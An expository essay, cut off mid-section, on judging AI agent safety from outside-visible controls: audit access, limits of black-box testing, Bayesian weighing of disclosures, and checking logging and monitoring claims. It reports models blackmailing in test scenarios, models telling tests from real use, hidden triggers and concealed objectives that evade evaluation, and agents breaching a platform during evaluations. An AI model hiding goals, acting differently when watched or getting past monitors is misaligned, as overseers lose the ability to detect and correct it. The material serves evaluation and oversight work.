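# Judging whether an AI system is safe from the controls outsiders can see

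## What an outsider can see and what has to be inferred

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, such as reading email, editing files or making payments. Companies that buy agents can rarely inspect the model inside. Suppose a retailer is choosing between two agents to answer customers and issue refunds. Both vendors withhold the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its activations (the values it computes while running), its training data and its training process. One vendor publishes a long safety report and describes how its staff monitor the agent, while the other offers security certificates and a page of principles. The retailer wants to know which agent is less likely to pay out money it should not or leak customer records.

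Insurers, regulators and journalists face much the same task. They work from observable controls and must infer everything else. Observable controls are practices for preventing, catching or limiting harm from an AI system that leave some trace outside the company, such as activity logs, release reviews, incident reports, certificates and outside audits.

The retailer's position is typical. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents from public information as of the end of 2025. Developers kept 23 of the 30 fully closed at the product level. They disclosed no results of internal safety tests for 25, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. Products for businesses were the most opaque, with nothing public on 66% of the safety items. Certificates were easier to find, and only five agents lacked any documented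 compliance standard. HubSpot, for instance, lists certifications for its agent builder, Breeze, and mentions a penetration test (an authorised break-in attempt) by an outside firm, but gives neither the method nor the results. The researchers recorded what companies publish and ran no tests of their own, so a vendor that published no results may still have tested its product thoroughly.

### Alignment and safety

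The retailer's question treats two properties as one, though a system can have either without the other. Deployed alignment is whether the system, in actual use, pursues what its developer and users intend. Deployment safety is whether the model and its controls together keep serious harm below a stated rate. An agent that grants any refund once a customer threatens a bad review is poorly aligned, but the retailer may lose very little if the payment software rejects refunds above $50 and a member of staff checks the rest each morning. An agent that reliably tries to do what the retailer wants can still lose a great deal of money if nothing caps its payments and fraudsters learn how to fool it.

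Safety cases contain the same split. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer normally writes it, and a regulator or other evaluator decides whether it holds. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) separates "control" arguments from "trustworthiness" arguments. In a control argument, the developer assumes that some models and users will try their best available route to disaster, and shows that the restrictions around the model stop them. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer grants that the model could cause the disaster but claims that it will not, because it behaves as intended across a wide range of circumstances. Developers use both. METR (2026), an outside evaluator of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. In that case, Anthropic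 made the general claim that models from its current training practices are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. It also listed the factors that would limit each possible route to sabotage.

Evidence about controls bears mainly on deployment safety. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) say in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that controls bound the risk if the deployment protocol holds, while evidence from inside the model bounds it if the model has a certain property. The retailer can learn almost nothing from a spending cap about what the agent would do without one. It can learn somewhat more from logs, because a long and complete record with no attempts at misconduct is more likely from a well-aligned agent than from a badly aligned one.

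Good controls can therefore make a poorly aligned model tolerable, but perhaps only for a while. They work as long as the model cannot get round them and people can still follow what it does. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute that draws on 25 expert interviews, examines how well current oversight would hold up as AI systems become more capable, and how it could degrade. A favourable safety verdict therefore needs to state its date and the version of the product it covers.

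### The control exists, it operates, it reduces harm

"We filter dangerous requests" can mean that a filter exists, that it operates on the relevant traffic, or that it reduces harm. Security assessors have long distinguished these meanings. Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), the US standards agency's procedure for security and privacy controls, they determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

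A safeguard can exist without running on all of a model's traffic, as an episode at Anthropic shows. The company uses classifiers to block its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and first released models with these filters in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without screening that could have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker. The gap became public through Anthropic's own report. An outsider who tested the filters in 2025 could have correctly concluded that they existed and ran on the public product, but would not have learned whether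 they ran on the contractors' traffic.

Written instructions are even weaker evidence. Some developers publish their system prompts, the text that tells a model how to behave before a user types anything. In *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) accept that these prompts reveal what the developer wants and help to track changes. But an instruction's effect varies with its phrasing, the length of the conversation and the model, so a regulator who approves the wording risks certifying what the developer intends rather than how the model performs.

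The claim that a control reduces harm is the hardest to support, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the control. Francesca Gomez made such a comparison in a 2025 experiment that Seth and Sankarapu discuss. Leading models had resorted to blackmail in test scenarios where their goals conflicted with their employer's, and adding escalation controls cut the rate substantially. Seth and Sankarapu's reading is that the underlying propensity remained, so the experiment is evidence of improved safety but not of improved alignment. Customers almost never see this kind of comparison for the product they are offered.

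### Who gets to see what

Much of the field's vocabulary for access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). "Black-box" access means sending inputs and reading outputs. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words. "White-box" access means full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers the surrounding code, documentation, data and internal test results.

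| Level | What it lets a judge do | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Read policies, safety reports and certificates | Anyone |
| Queries (black-box) | Choose inputs and watch the outputs | Any customer; a few evaluators before release |
| Company records (outside-the-box) | Compare public claims with what the company wrote down for itself | A few reviewers whom the developer admits, such as METR |
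| Internals (grey- or white-box) | Measure activations, or retrain the model to expose dormant abilities | The developer; very few outsiders |

The levels of access don't form a strict order, since a reviewer may read confidential files without having access to the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the practice of December 2025 and found that most professional evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and that grey- and white-box access remained highly limited. It also proposes grading audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two respected evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice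 for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. When a vendor's page describes a model as "independently tested", it may therefore mean only that evaluators spent a few days entering prompts as ordinary users.

Access to company records can change an outsider's verdict. For the sabotage review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report and other materials. METR also used non-public material for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was judging the argument, so the risk may still be low. A buyer with only the published text would have had less evidence. As Brundage and colleagues observe, public information rarely gives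 the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

### Why querying the system does not settle the matter

The retailer can at least test the agents. Suppose one of them fails badly in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, at random, and the retailer runs 10,000 test sessions. The retailer would see no failures about 90% of the time (0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905). In live use, at 10,000 sessions a day, the failure would occur about once every ten days. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once beforehand, the retailer would need to run about 300,000 test sessions. A clean test of 10,000 sessions does put an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit is much higher than 1 in 100,000.

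That arithmetic assumes that test sessions resemble real ones. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out what happens when they do not. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives exactly the same answers except on certain inputs, the triggers. Triggers are rare in the tests and common in use, and the evaluator sees only outputs and has no sample of real use. Write ε for the share of test inputs that are triggers, δ for their share in use, m for the number of tests and L for the extra harm on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then any method of estimating the risk from the answers will be wrong, on average and for at least one of the two models, by at least

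(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

The last factor is the chance that no test hits a trigger. If none does, the two models give identical answers, so an evaluator has to give them the same score. For example, an evaluator might run 10,000 tests when triggers appear in 1 of 100,000 test inputs but 1 of 10 real ones. If every trigger causes full harm, the true risk is either zero or 10%, depending on the model, and the average error is at least 2.3 percentage points whatever statistical method the evaluator uses.

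Srivastava constructs worst-case models for this result and does not claim that ordinary training produces them. The theorem for evaluators who choose each question based on earlier answers is much weaker. In the worst case, these evaluators are no more likely to hit a trigger, but the guaranteed error scales with ε instead of δ, which makes it negligible in this example. The large gap returns only under the cryptographic assumption that the trigger works like a lock for which the evaluator has no key.

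A buyer can do the most about the assumption that there is no sample of real use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers test mostly in dry weather and then sell to someone who lives with snow. A retailer can run a pilot on its own customers' messages, in their languages and during the holiday rush, and so bring ε closer to δ. But failures that are rare in real use remain hard to find, and the model may treat the pilot as a test. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous position paper from 2026, cites a 2025 experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of actual use. It scored 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.92 for the human baseline.

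On a narrow enough task, outside measurement can do better than this suggests. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure probability and a domain of inputs. A statistical method then computes an upper bound on the failure rate without access to internals. The method disturbs inputs at random within set limits, records how confident the network is in its best wrong answer, and fits a curve to those scores. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where an exact count is feasible, the estimates came within 1% of the true probability. The method assumes a fixed domain and no deliberate attacks. It also requires the scores to follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation, and Levy and Perl concede that the scores do not always do so. A refund agent does not meet the first two conditions, because strangers write its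 inputs and some of them have a financial motive to deceive it.

### Whether a judge needs the internals

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need access to a model's internals because queries alone are not enough. At the time, voluntary outside audits of leading models consisted mainly of queries. Testers cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. With queries alone, they also cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who has the weights can search for failures far more efficiently and can retrain the model to check for hidden abilities.

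Seth and Sankarapu regard behavioural tests as sufficient for showing that a model has some ability, or that its bias stays within limits. But these tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same results as a model that has none. In one set of experiments, probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, detected 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The experimenters had access that independent verifiers lack under current rules. Seth and Sankarapu concede that methods for interpreting a model's internals are too immature to rule out hidden objectives on their own.

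*The Open-Box Fallacy* argues that a system's internals should not decide whether anyone may use it. Hospitals authorise surgeons by relying on examinations, supervised practice, outcome monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence, without a theory of how a surgeon's brain reaches a decision. On this view, access to internals is unnecessary where people can check the outputs independently. It is also insufficient, because a perfectly understood model may still have no one monitoring it and no one answerable for it. Understanding a model may not give people control over it either. In one clinical study the paper cites, the rate at which hazards could be detected in a model's internal representations was 53 percentage points higher than the rate at which its output reflected them. It also argues that permission should be given for a particular use, because AI ability varies between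 tasks. Consultants in a field experiment did better with AI on many tasks, but on one complex task those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer.

Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Casper and colleagues ask what makes an audit rigorous, while *The Open-Box Fallacy* asks what should justify permitting a particular use, and a regulator could accept both answers. The real conflict is over concealed aims, though *The Open-Box Fallacy* concedes that inspecting a model's internals plausibly gives the most direct signal of a deceptive objective, and is necessary where no other signal is reliable. The surgeon analogy is also weakest for concealed aims, because a surgeon harms one patient at a time and a board can suspend the surgeon after a few mistakes, whereas every copy of a model shares the same hidden fault and the first visible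 failure may be large.

The anonymous paper probably has the stronger argument in the retailer's case. Wrong refunds are small, visible and reversible, so a cap and a daily check help more than inspecting the weights would. An insurer covering an agent that can move a bank's reserves can't count on any of that in the agent's mistakes, and it can't learn from queries or company records what the agent would do with an opportunity it has not yet had.

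## How far one observation should change the judgement

Outward evidence should still move the insurer's opinion somewhat, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. The judge starts with the odds that a product is safe and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of whatever has come to light:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observation if safe ÷ its probability if unsafe)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours safety, which here means deployment safety rather than alignment, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely either way, because it then leaves every earlier opinion unchanged. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

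Many large AI developers publish a safety framework, a document describing how they will test models for severe risks and respond to the results. Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a developer is safe, and believes that 90% of safe developers and 80% of unsafe ones publish a framework. Publication multiplies the odds by 90/80, or 1.125, so the probability of safety becomes 1.125/2.125, or 53%. The table compares this with a seeded test, in which someone plants a known fault or a harmless imitation of misconduct to see whether a control catches it. All the percentages are illustrative.

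| Observation | If safe | If unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a framework | 90% | 80% | 1.13 | 53% |
| Publishes no framework | 10% | 20% | 0.50 | 33% |
| Passes a seeded test | 60% | 15% | 4.0 | 80% |
| Fails a seeded test | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | 32% |

Publication changes the judge's estimate by 3 points, and its absence changes it by 17. When nearly every vendor adopts a practice, its absence is more informative than its presence. The reverse is true of a rare practice, such as publishing internal safety results. If half of all vendors are safe, and 25% of the safe ones and 8% of the unsafe ones publish these results, the overall rate roughly matches the five in 30 that Staufer and colleagues found. Publishing would then raise the probability that a vendor is safe from 50% to 76%, while not publishing would lower it only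 to 45%.

The starting odds matter too. After seeing the same seeded test passed, a judge who began at 10% moves to 31% and one who began at 90% moves to 97%, so the two can agree entirely about the test and still disagree about the product.

A new law can change how much an observation should shift the judgement. California has required frontier developers to publish a framework since 1 January 2026, with relief for smaller companies, as Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains. If the law covers a developer, publication is now evidence of little more than willingness to obey it, and a missing framework is a worse sign than before. A missing framework means much less for an exempt start-up. The state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror what the industry already does, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*,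 an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Compliance with them therefore probably does little to distinguish developers.

A judge can learn more from a framework's contents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They measure written commitments, though, and a company may do more or less than it commits to.

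### What imitation would cost

A judge can often estimate a ratio by asking how much it would cost an unsafe developer to produce the same observation. This reasoning comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which employers can see an applicant's schooling but not the applicant's productivity. In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level y* and 1 to everyone else.

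A less productive worker who gets the schooling ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than the wage of 1 without it if y* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. When y* is between 1 and 2, schooling therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though it makes nobody more productive in this model.

An AI developer's act is a costly signal if it would cost an unsafe developer more than it gains from looking safe, but costs a safe developer less than it gains. If a long safety report costs a million dollars whoever commissions it, safe and unsafe developers have the same reason to pay for it, so the expense alone doesn't make it a signal. A more expensive signal isn't always more informative, either. In Spence's example, an education threshold of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1, and the productive workers bear the extra cost.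 Spence also points out that a characteristic can be a signal for one kind of job and not for another. Similarly, a security certificate may be cheaper for a company with disciplined engineers, and so be evidence about its engineering, without being evidence about what its model is trying to do.

Warranties come closer to meeting the condition. Grossman (1981) argues in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that a warranty against breakdown can replace a guarantee of quality when quality is hard to verify but breakdowns are easy to see. Suppose the refund agent's vendor would earn $60,000 a year from the retailer's contract. If the vendor promises to reimburse every wrongful refund, it might expect to pay out $5,000 a year on a safe agent and $150,000 on an unsafe one, so it gains by making the promise only if its agent is safe.

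A vendor's promise to cover losses is weaker evidence of safety when the vendor may be mistaken, because one that wrongly believes its agent is safe will offer the same terms. A company close to bankruptcy also risks little by promising compensation it will never have to pay. Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, but a retailer with full cover might stop checking refunds each morning, making failures more likely. For the agent that can move a bank's reserves, the loss could exceed everything the vendor owns.

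Promises about future conduct are usually much easier to make. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reserves the word "commitment" for cases where a party cannot back out or would be significantly worse off for doing so. Many pledges in safety frameworks are not commitments by that standard. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause development unilaterally as they approach a danger threshold, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of expert grades compiled by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

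Revisions can also be hard to notice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 instances of commitments across successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64% of material changes on a strict reading, or 30% on a lenient one. A language model did the first round of coding, and no other person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but a developer that rewrites a promise before breaking it may avoid the fine.

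### What silence reveals

Grossman's paper also has a well-known argument about what a buyer can infer when a seller withholds information. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the buyer knows the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but not lie. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Any seller with apples in the box therefore does best to give the true number. Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it, provided communication is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing. The buyer then assumes the worst, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

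The retailer could treat every missing test result as a bad one only if the developer had the result, the retailer knew this, and disclosure was free and checkable. An AI developer may never have run the test, or may fear that publishing the results would help attackers. Buyers also have to be suspicious enough when information is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the players who were meant to receive the information were not sceptical enough when it was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback.

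Maricopa County in Arizona nearly met the theory's conditions, yet a restaurant's silence still did not mean it had the worst grade. From October 2011, when an inspector arrived unannounced, the restaurant's manager had to decide before the inspection began whether to have the hygiene grade posted online. The county published the detailed violations either way, so Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, could work out the grade each silent restaurant would have received.

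Only 58% of about 65,000 inspections led to a posted grade. The rate was 66% for A restaurants, 49% for Bs, and 30% for Cs and Ds. An A restaurant was therefore about half as likely as a C or D to have no posted grade (34% against 70%), a likelihood ratio of 0.49. Yet 49% of the restaurants with no posted grade would have received an A. These figures imply that around 60% of all restaurants merited an A, so a diner who saw no grade should have lowered the probability of an A by only about 11 percentage points.

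Among A-grade restaurants, 60% of those with no violations at their latest inspection posted their grade, compared with 67% of those with one to three minor violations. A diner who already knew that a restaurant had an A should therefore have taken a missing grade card as a slightly good sign. Bederson and colleagues attribute this partly to countersignalling, in which the best sellers stay quiet to distinguish themselves from average ones that advertise their quality. A job candidate who expects a glowing reference may leave out good grades for the same reason. A-grade restaurants with better online reviews and better inspection histories were also less likely to post, and the pattern did not appear among the lower grades. Other causes probably contributed, such as managers being unable to predict their grade and diners paying little attention. Top business schools are likewise the least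 likely to disclose their rankings, and mid-ranked schools the most likely, according to research cited in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018).

An AI developer with a strong reputation may not bother with a certificate that a newcomer advertises. The retailer can narrow down the explanations by asking each vendor whether it ran a particular test and what happened, and by offering to keep the answer confidential. A vendor that still refuses can no longer say that nobody asked or that publication would help attackers, so its refusal should count against it more than a missing web page would.

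### Repeated claims and rewarded measures

A judge can multiply likelihood ratios only if each new ratio takes account of the evidence already in hand. Suppose a vendor's safety framework, its model card (the fact sheet that accompanies a model) and its answers to a questionnaire would each have a likelihood ratio of 2 if read alone. If they were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 8 and raise the probability that the product is safe from 50% to 89%. But if one team wrote all three from the same internal summary, the model card and the answers would almost certainly agree with the framework whether or not the product is safe. Once the judge has read the framework, the other two ratios fall to about 1, and the probability stays near 67%.

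A company's claim is harder to recognise as a repeat when an outside organisation reports it. A tracker by the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded some developers' frameworks as "substantially implemented" based on the companies' own survey responses. A journalist who treats that entry and the company's statement as separate evidence counts the same claim twice. For the institute's 2026 index, seven experts grade nine companies from public material and survey answers. Their average should be steadier than one reviewer's opinion, but all seven read the same evidence, so any error in it affects every grade.

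Rewards create another problem because they can turn a measure into a target. Goodhart's law, as Hochberg (2026) states it in *Fixed or just hidden?*, is that such a measure stops reliably measuring what it was designed to measure. This can happen through selection. For example, Hochberg notes that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, before releasing Llama 4.

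Reporting only the best of several results can sharply reduce the likelihood ratio of a pass. In the seeded test, 60% of safe products and 15% of unsafe ones pass, which gives a ratio of 4. If each vendor enters five variants with independent results and reports only the best, 99% of safe vendors and 56% of unsafe ones will have a pass to report, and the ratio drops to 1.8. With 27 variants, 99% of unsafe vendors will have one too, so the judge needs to know how many variants were tried before treating a pass as more than negligible evidence of safety.

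A developer can also improve its paperwork without improving its product. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which organisations disclose information or comply with formal metrics that do little for safety. Developers could do this with Stelling and colleagues' scores if buyers began to rely on them. A developer could score 54%, three times the median, by copying the best commitment any of its peers had made on each criterion, without changing how it runs its models.

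### Where the ratios come from

The main weakness of this method is that the ratios for AI are judgements. Bederson and colleagues could calculate theirs because the county inspected every restaurant, including those that disclosed nothing. There is no comparable record of which AI developers turned out to be safe. Stelling and colleagues note that older high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that some AI harms may be too large or irreversible to learn from in this way.

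The 2026 index is too weak a basis for measuring how strongly a published safety framework indicates safety. All three companies with an overall grade of C or better have published one, compared with two of the six below C (Meta and xAI, which got an F). If the grade stands in for safety, publication has a likelihood ratio of 3. But safety frameworks are one of the six areas the experts grade, so the calculation is partly circular. The sample is also tiny, and the grades are opinions about companies' practices rather than counts of harm.

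Real data can still rule out some guesses. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies promised in May 2024 to publish a framework and four more joined them later, but only twelve companies, about 60% of those that promised, have published one. The overall rate must lie between the rates for safe and unsafe developers, so the 90% and 80% in the table can't both be right for this group. If half of the companies are safe, rates of 75% and 45% would fit, and publication would raise the probability that a company is safe from 50% to 63%.

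It also helps to check whether different guesses would change the decision. If the likelihood ratio for a passed seeded test might be anywhere from 2 to 8, a judge who starts at even odds ends up between 67% and 89% confident. A buyer who must be 95% confident before signing needs more evidence anywhere in that range.

### Questions to put to any observable

Suppose the refund agent's vendor announces that an outside firm attacked its product and found no critical flaws. The retailer can start by asking what an unsafe vendor would have to spend or risk to make the same announcement. Safe and unsafe vendors would both pay the firm's fee, so the fee doesn't help the retailer tell them apart. An unsafe vendor would risk more only if the attack was likely to expose it.

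The likelihood ratio also depends on who selected the evidence. The vendor probably chose the firm and the part of the product it attacked, and may have waited for the result before deciding whether to announce it. If the vendor had promised beforehand to publish whatever the firm found, the same clean result would justify a higher ratio.

The retailer should also consider whether the exercise could have come out badly. Testers attacking a demonstration copy that cannot issue refunds would find no way to steal money, even if the product were very weak. The retailer should ask what would have counted as a failure and whether any other product has failed the same exercise.

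The last question is whether this kind of evidence has predicted outcomes before. An insurer might be able to check by comparing the losses of customers whose vendors withstood such attacks with the losses of those whose vendors did not. Most buyers have no comparable data and should keep the ratio close to 1 unless the other answers are strong. The retailer could get better evidence by planting 50 fraudulent refund requests in a pilot. It would choose the requests and see every result, and a year later it could compare those results with the money it had lost.

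## Reading claims about logging and monitoring

Suppose the refund agent's vendor also states that it "logs every action and monitors the agent around the clock". Logging means recording what the system did. Monitoring means that people or software examine its behaviour so that someone can respond. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempted unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. It also says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

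A vendor could truthfully make this statement about a log that would be useless after a theft. An unsafe vendor can make it as easily as a safe one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The retailer can learn more by asking what the log contains and what happens to it.

### What a useful log contains

The log has to cover every use of the agent, including test copies, contractors' accounts and other software that calls it. Companies tend to leave gaps where they think the risk is low. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on its contractors' traffic. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during evaluations for which OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards.

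The retailer can check part of the log's coverage without the vendor's help. If its payment processor lists 4,310 refunds for a month and the vendor's log has 4,120, the log is missing 190, or about 4%. To check access to customer records the same way, the retailer would need the database's own list of who opened which records.

Each entry also needs enough detail for someone to reconstruct what happened. "Refund issued, $40" is little help to an investigator. They could more easily tell whether a fraudster fooled the agent or a new version misread the refund policy if the entry also gave the time, the customer's messages, the version of the model, the instructions in force and any human approval. It's better for the payment software to write the entry, because an agent may repeat its mistakes when it summarises its own work. But detailed entries fill the log with customers' personal data,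 which the vendor then has to protect.

After an incident, the vendor may have a motive to change the log. Append-only storage accepts new entries and refuses edits and deletions, but whoever administers the storage may be able to switch that rule off. Chained hashes make changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard function, H, computes from any piece of data. If one character of the data changes, so does the fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to construct different data with the same fingerprint. In a chained log, the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the one before it:

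h_n = H(h_(n−1), entry_n)

If someone edits entry 500 in a log of 10,000, fingerprint 500 no longer matches, and correcting it changes every later fingerprint. An insider who controls the whole log could edit the entry and recompute all 9,501 fingerprints from 500 onward. Outside timestamps make this detectable because each night the vendor sends the latest fingerprint to the retailer or to a timestamping service, which stores it with the date. The insider can still alter today's entries before tonight's fingerprint is sent, but any change to yesterday's will produce a fingerprint that doesn't match the stored copy.

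These measures protect entries only after the software has written them. A false entry gets a valid fingerprint, and an event the software never recorded leaves no break in the chain, so the comparison with the payment processor's list is still necessary.

The vendor must also keep the log long enough. If customers can dispute a charge for 120 days but the vendor deletes entries after 30, the evidence for many disputes will be gone before anyone asks for it.

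### From a record to a response

Even a complete and unaltered log prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. For the vendor to catch a bad act, the log has to cover it, a monitor has to flag it, a person has to review the flag, and the reviewer has to pass it to someone who can intervene. Suppose the vendor's rates for these steps are 90%, 80%, 50% and 90%:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.324

The vendor catches about 32% of bad acts, although three of its four rates are 80% or higher. Each rate applies only to the acts picked up at the previous step, so the 80% is the share of covered acts that the monitor flags. Buyers should ask about the worst rate, since a vendor will probably advertise its best. Here the worst is the share of flags that are reviewed. Reviewing every flag would double the share of bad acts caught to 65%, while perfect coverage would raise it only to 36%.

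False alarms can easily make review the weakest step. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 sessions a day, of which one is bad, and the monitor flags 80% of bad sessions and 1% of harmless ones. Reviewers will get about 100 false alerts a day and an average of 0.8 real ones, a ratio of 125 to 1. The vendor could still call this monitor "99% accurate". Making it more sensitive would catch more bad sessions but also produce more alerts, and reviewers might then get through a smaller share of them. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate and the number of people who read the alerts.

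The coverage rate in this calculation is the share of bad acts that the log covers, but a company can normally measure only the share of traffic it covers, which may be very different. If half of all bad acts occur in the 10% of traffic that nobody logs, the vendor catches 18% of bad acts instead of 32%. Such a concentration is plausible because a test environment or contractors' platform that lacks logging may lack other safeguards too.

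A vendor has more chances to catch a mistake that an agent repeats. If an agent makes the same bad refund five times and each has an independent 32% chance of being caught, the vendor will catch at least one about 85% of the time. But the chances are rarely independent, since a gap in monitoring that hides the first refund will probably hide the other four. An insurer also can't rely on repetition when an agent can move a bank's reserves, because one transfer may be enough to cause the loss and an alert the next morning would come too late.

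### Traces that outsiders can see

Customers and journalists rarely see a vendor's logs, but they can sometimes see evidence of how well the logging works. The table ranks this evidence by a judgement of how hard it would be to fake, with the hardest at the top.

| Trace | What it bears on | What staging it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Results of seeded tests that an outsider designed and timed | The whole chain, from coverage to response | Advance knowledge of the tests |
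| Time from event to notice, where a third party knows when the event happened | The speed of the whole chain | The third party's agreement to a false date |
| Incidents that the company found itself and disclosed | Detection, review and escalation | Publishing minor incidents and leaving out serious ones |
| Published coverage and miss rates | Coverage and detection | A flattering choice of traffic or test cases |
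| A statement that logs exist | Very little | Writing the statement |

With a seeded test, the judge needn't know any of the separate rates. If the retailer plants 50 fraudulent requests and 16 of them lead to an intervention, the vendor's whole chain catches about 32% of such requests, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 46%. Even if the vendor caught all 50, its true miss rate could be nearly 6%. The result covers only the kinds of fraud the retailer thought of, and it loses much of its value if the vendor's staff know when the test is happening.

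A company's count of the incidents it found itself is ambiguous, because 40 in a year could mean a good monitor or a bad agent. The count becomes informative when compared with incidents found some other way. Suppose customers report 20 wrongful refunds and the vendor can show that its monitor had already flagged 10 of them. The monitor then catches about half of the wrongful refunds that customers notice, and probably a smaller share of the rest, since errors that are obvious to customers tend to be easier for monitors to detect too.

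According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), in September 2026 the company disclosed six safety incidents and began rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally. A reader can judge the company's monitoring from such a list by looking for who noticed each incident and how long that took.

Published rates are easier to make misleading. A company can truthfully report 99% coverage of its public product while leaving out its internal agents, or a low miss rate on test cases that its monitor was built to catch. Someone with access to the company's systems could check such figures. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026) proposes six claims about a developer's monitoring for independent evaluators to test from inside the company, including claims about coverage, the monitor's capability, and whether the company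 would disclose an incident appropriately. Apollo Research, which published the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

### What compulsory logging did for road safety

A regulator might hope to avoid these difficulties by requiring everyone to keep good logs. The United States did this with truck drivers, who may legally drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all semi-trucks have had to carry an electronic logging device, which records working hours and is harder to manipulate than a paper logbook. The Department of Transportation had estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

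Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested whether it did. They analysed four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Eight large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them and they served as the control group. The researchers compared these carriers with the smaller ones most likely to have waited until the law required the devices. Bad weather or a busy season should affect both groups, so a change among the small carriers alone is more likely to come from the mandate.

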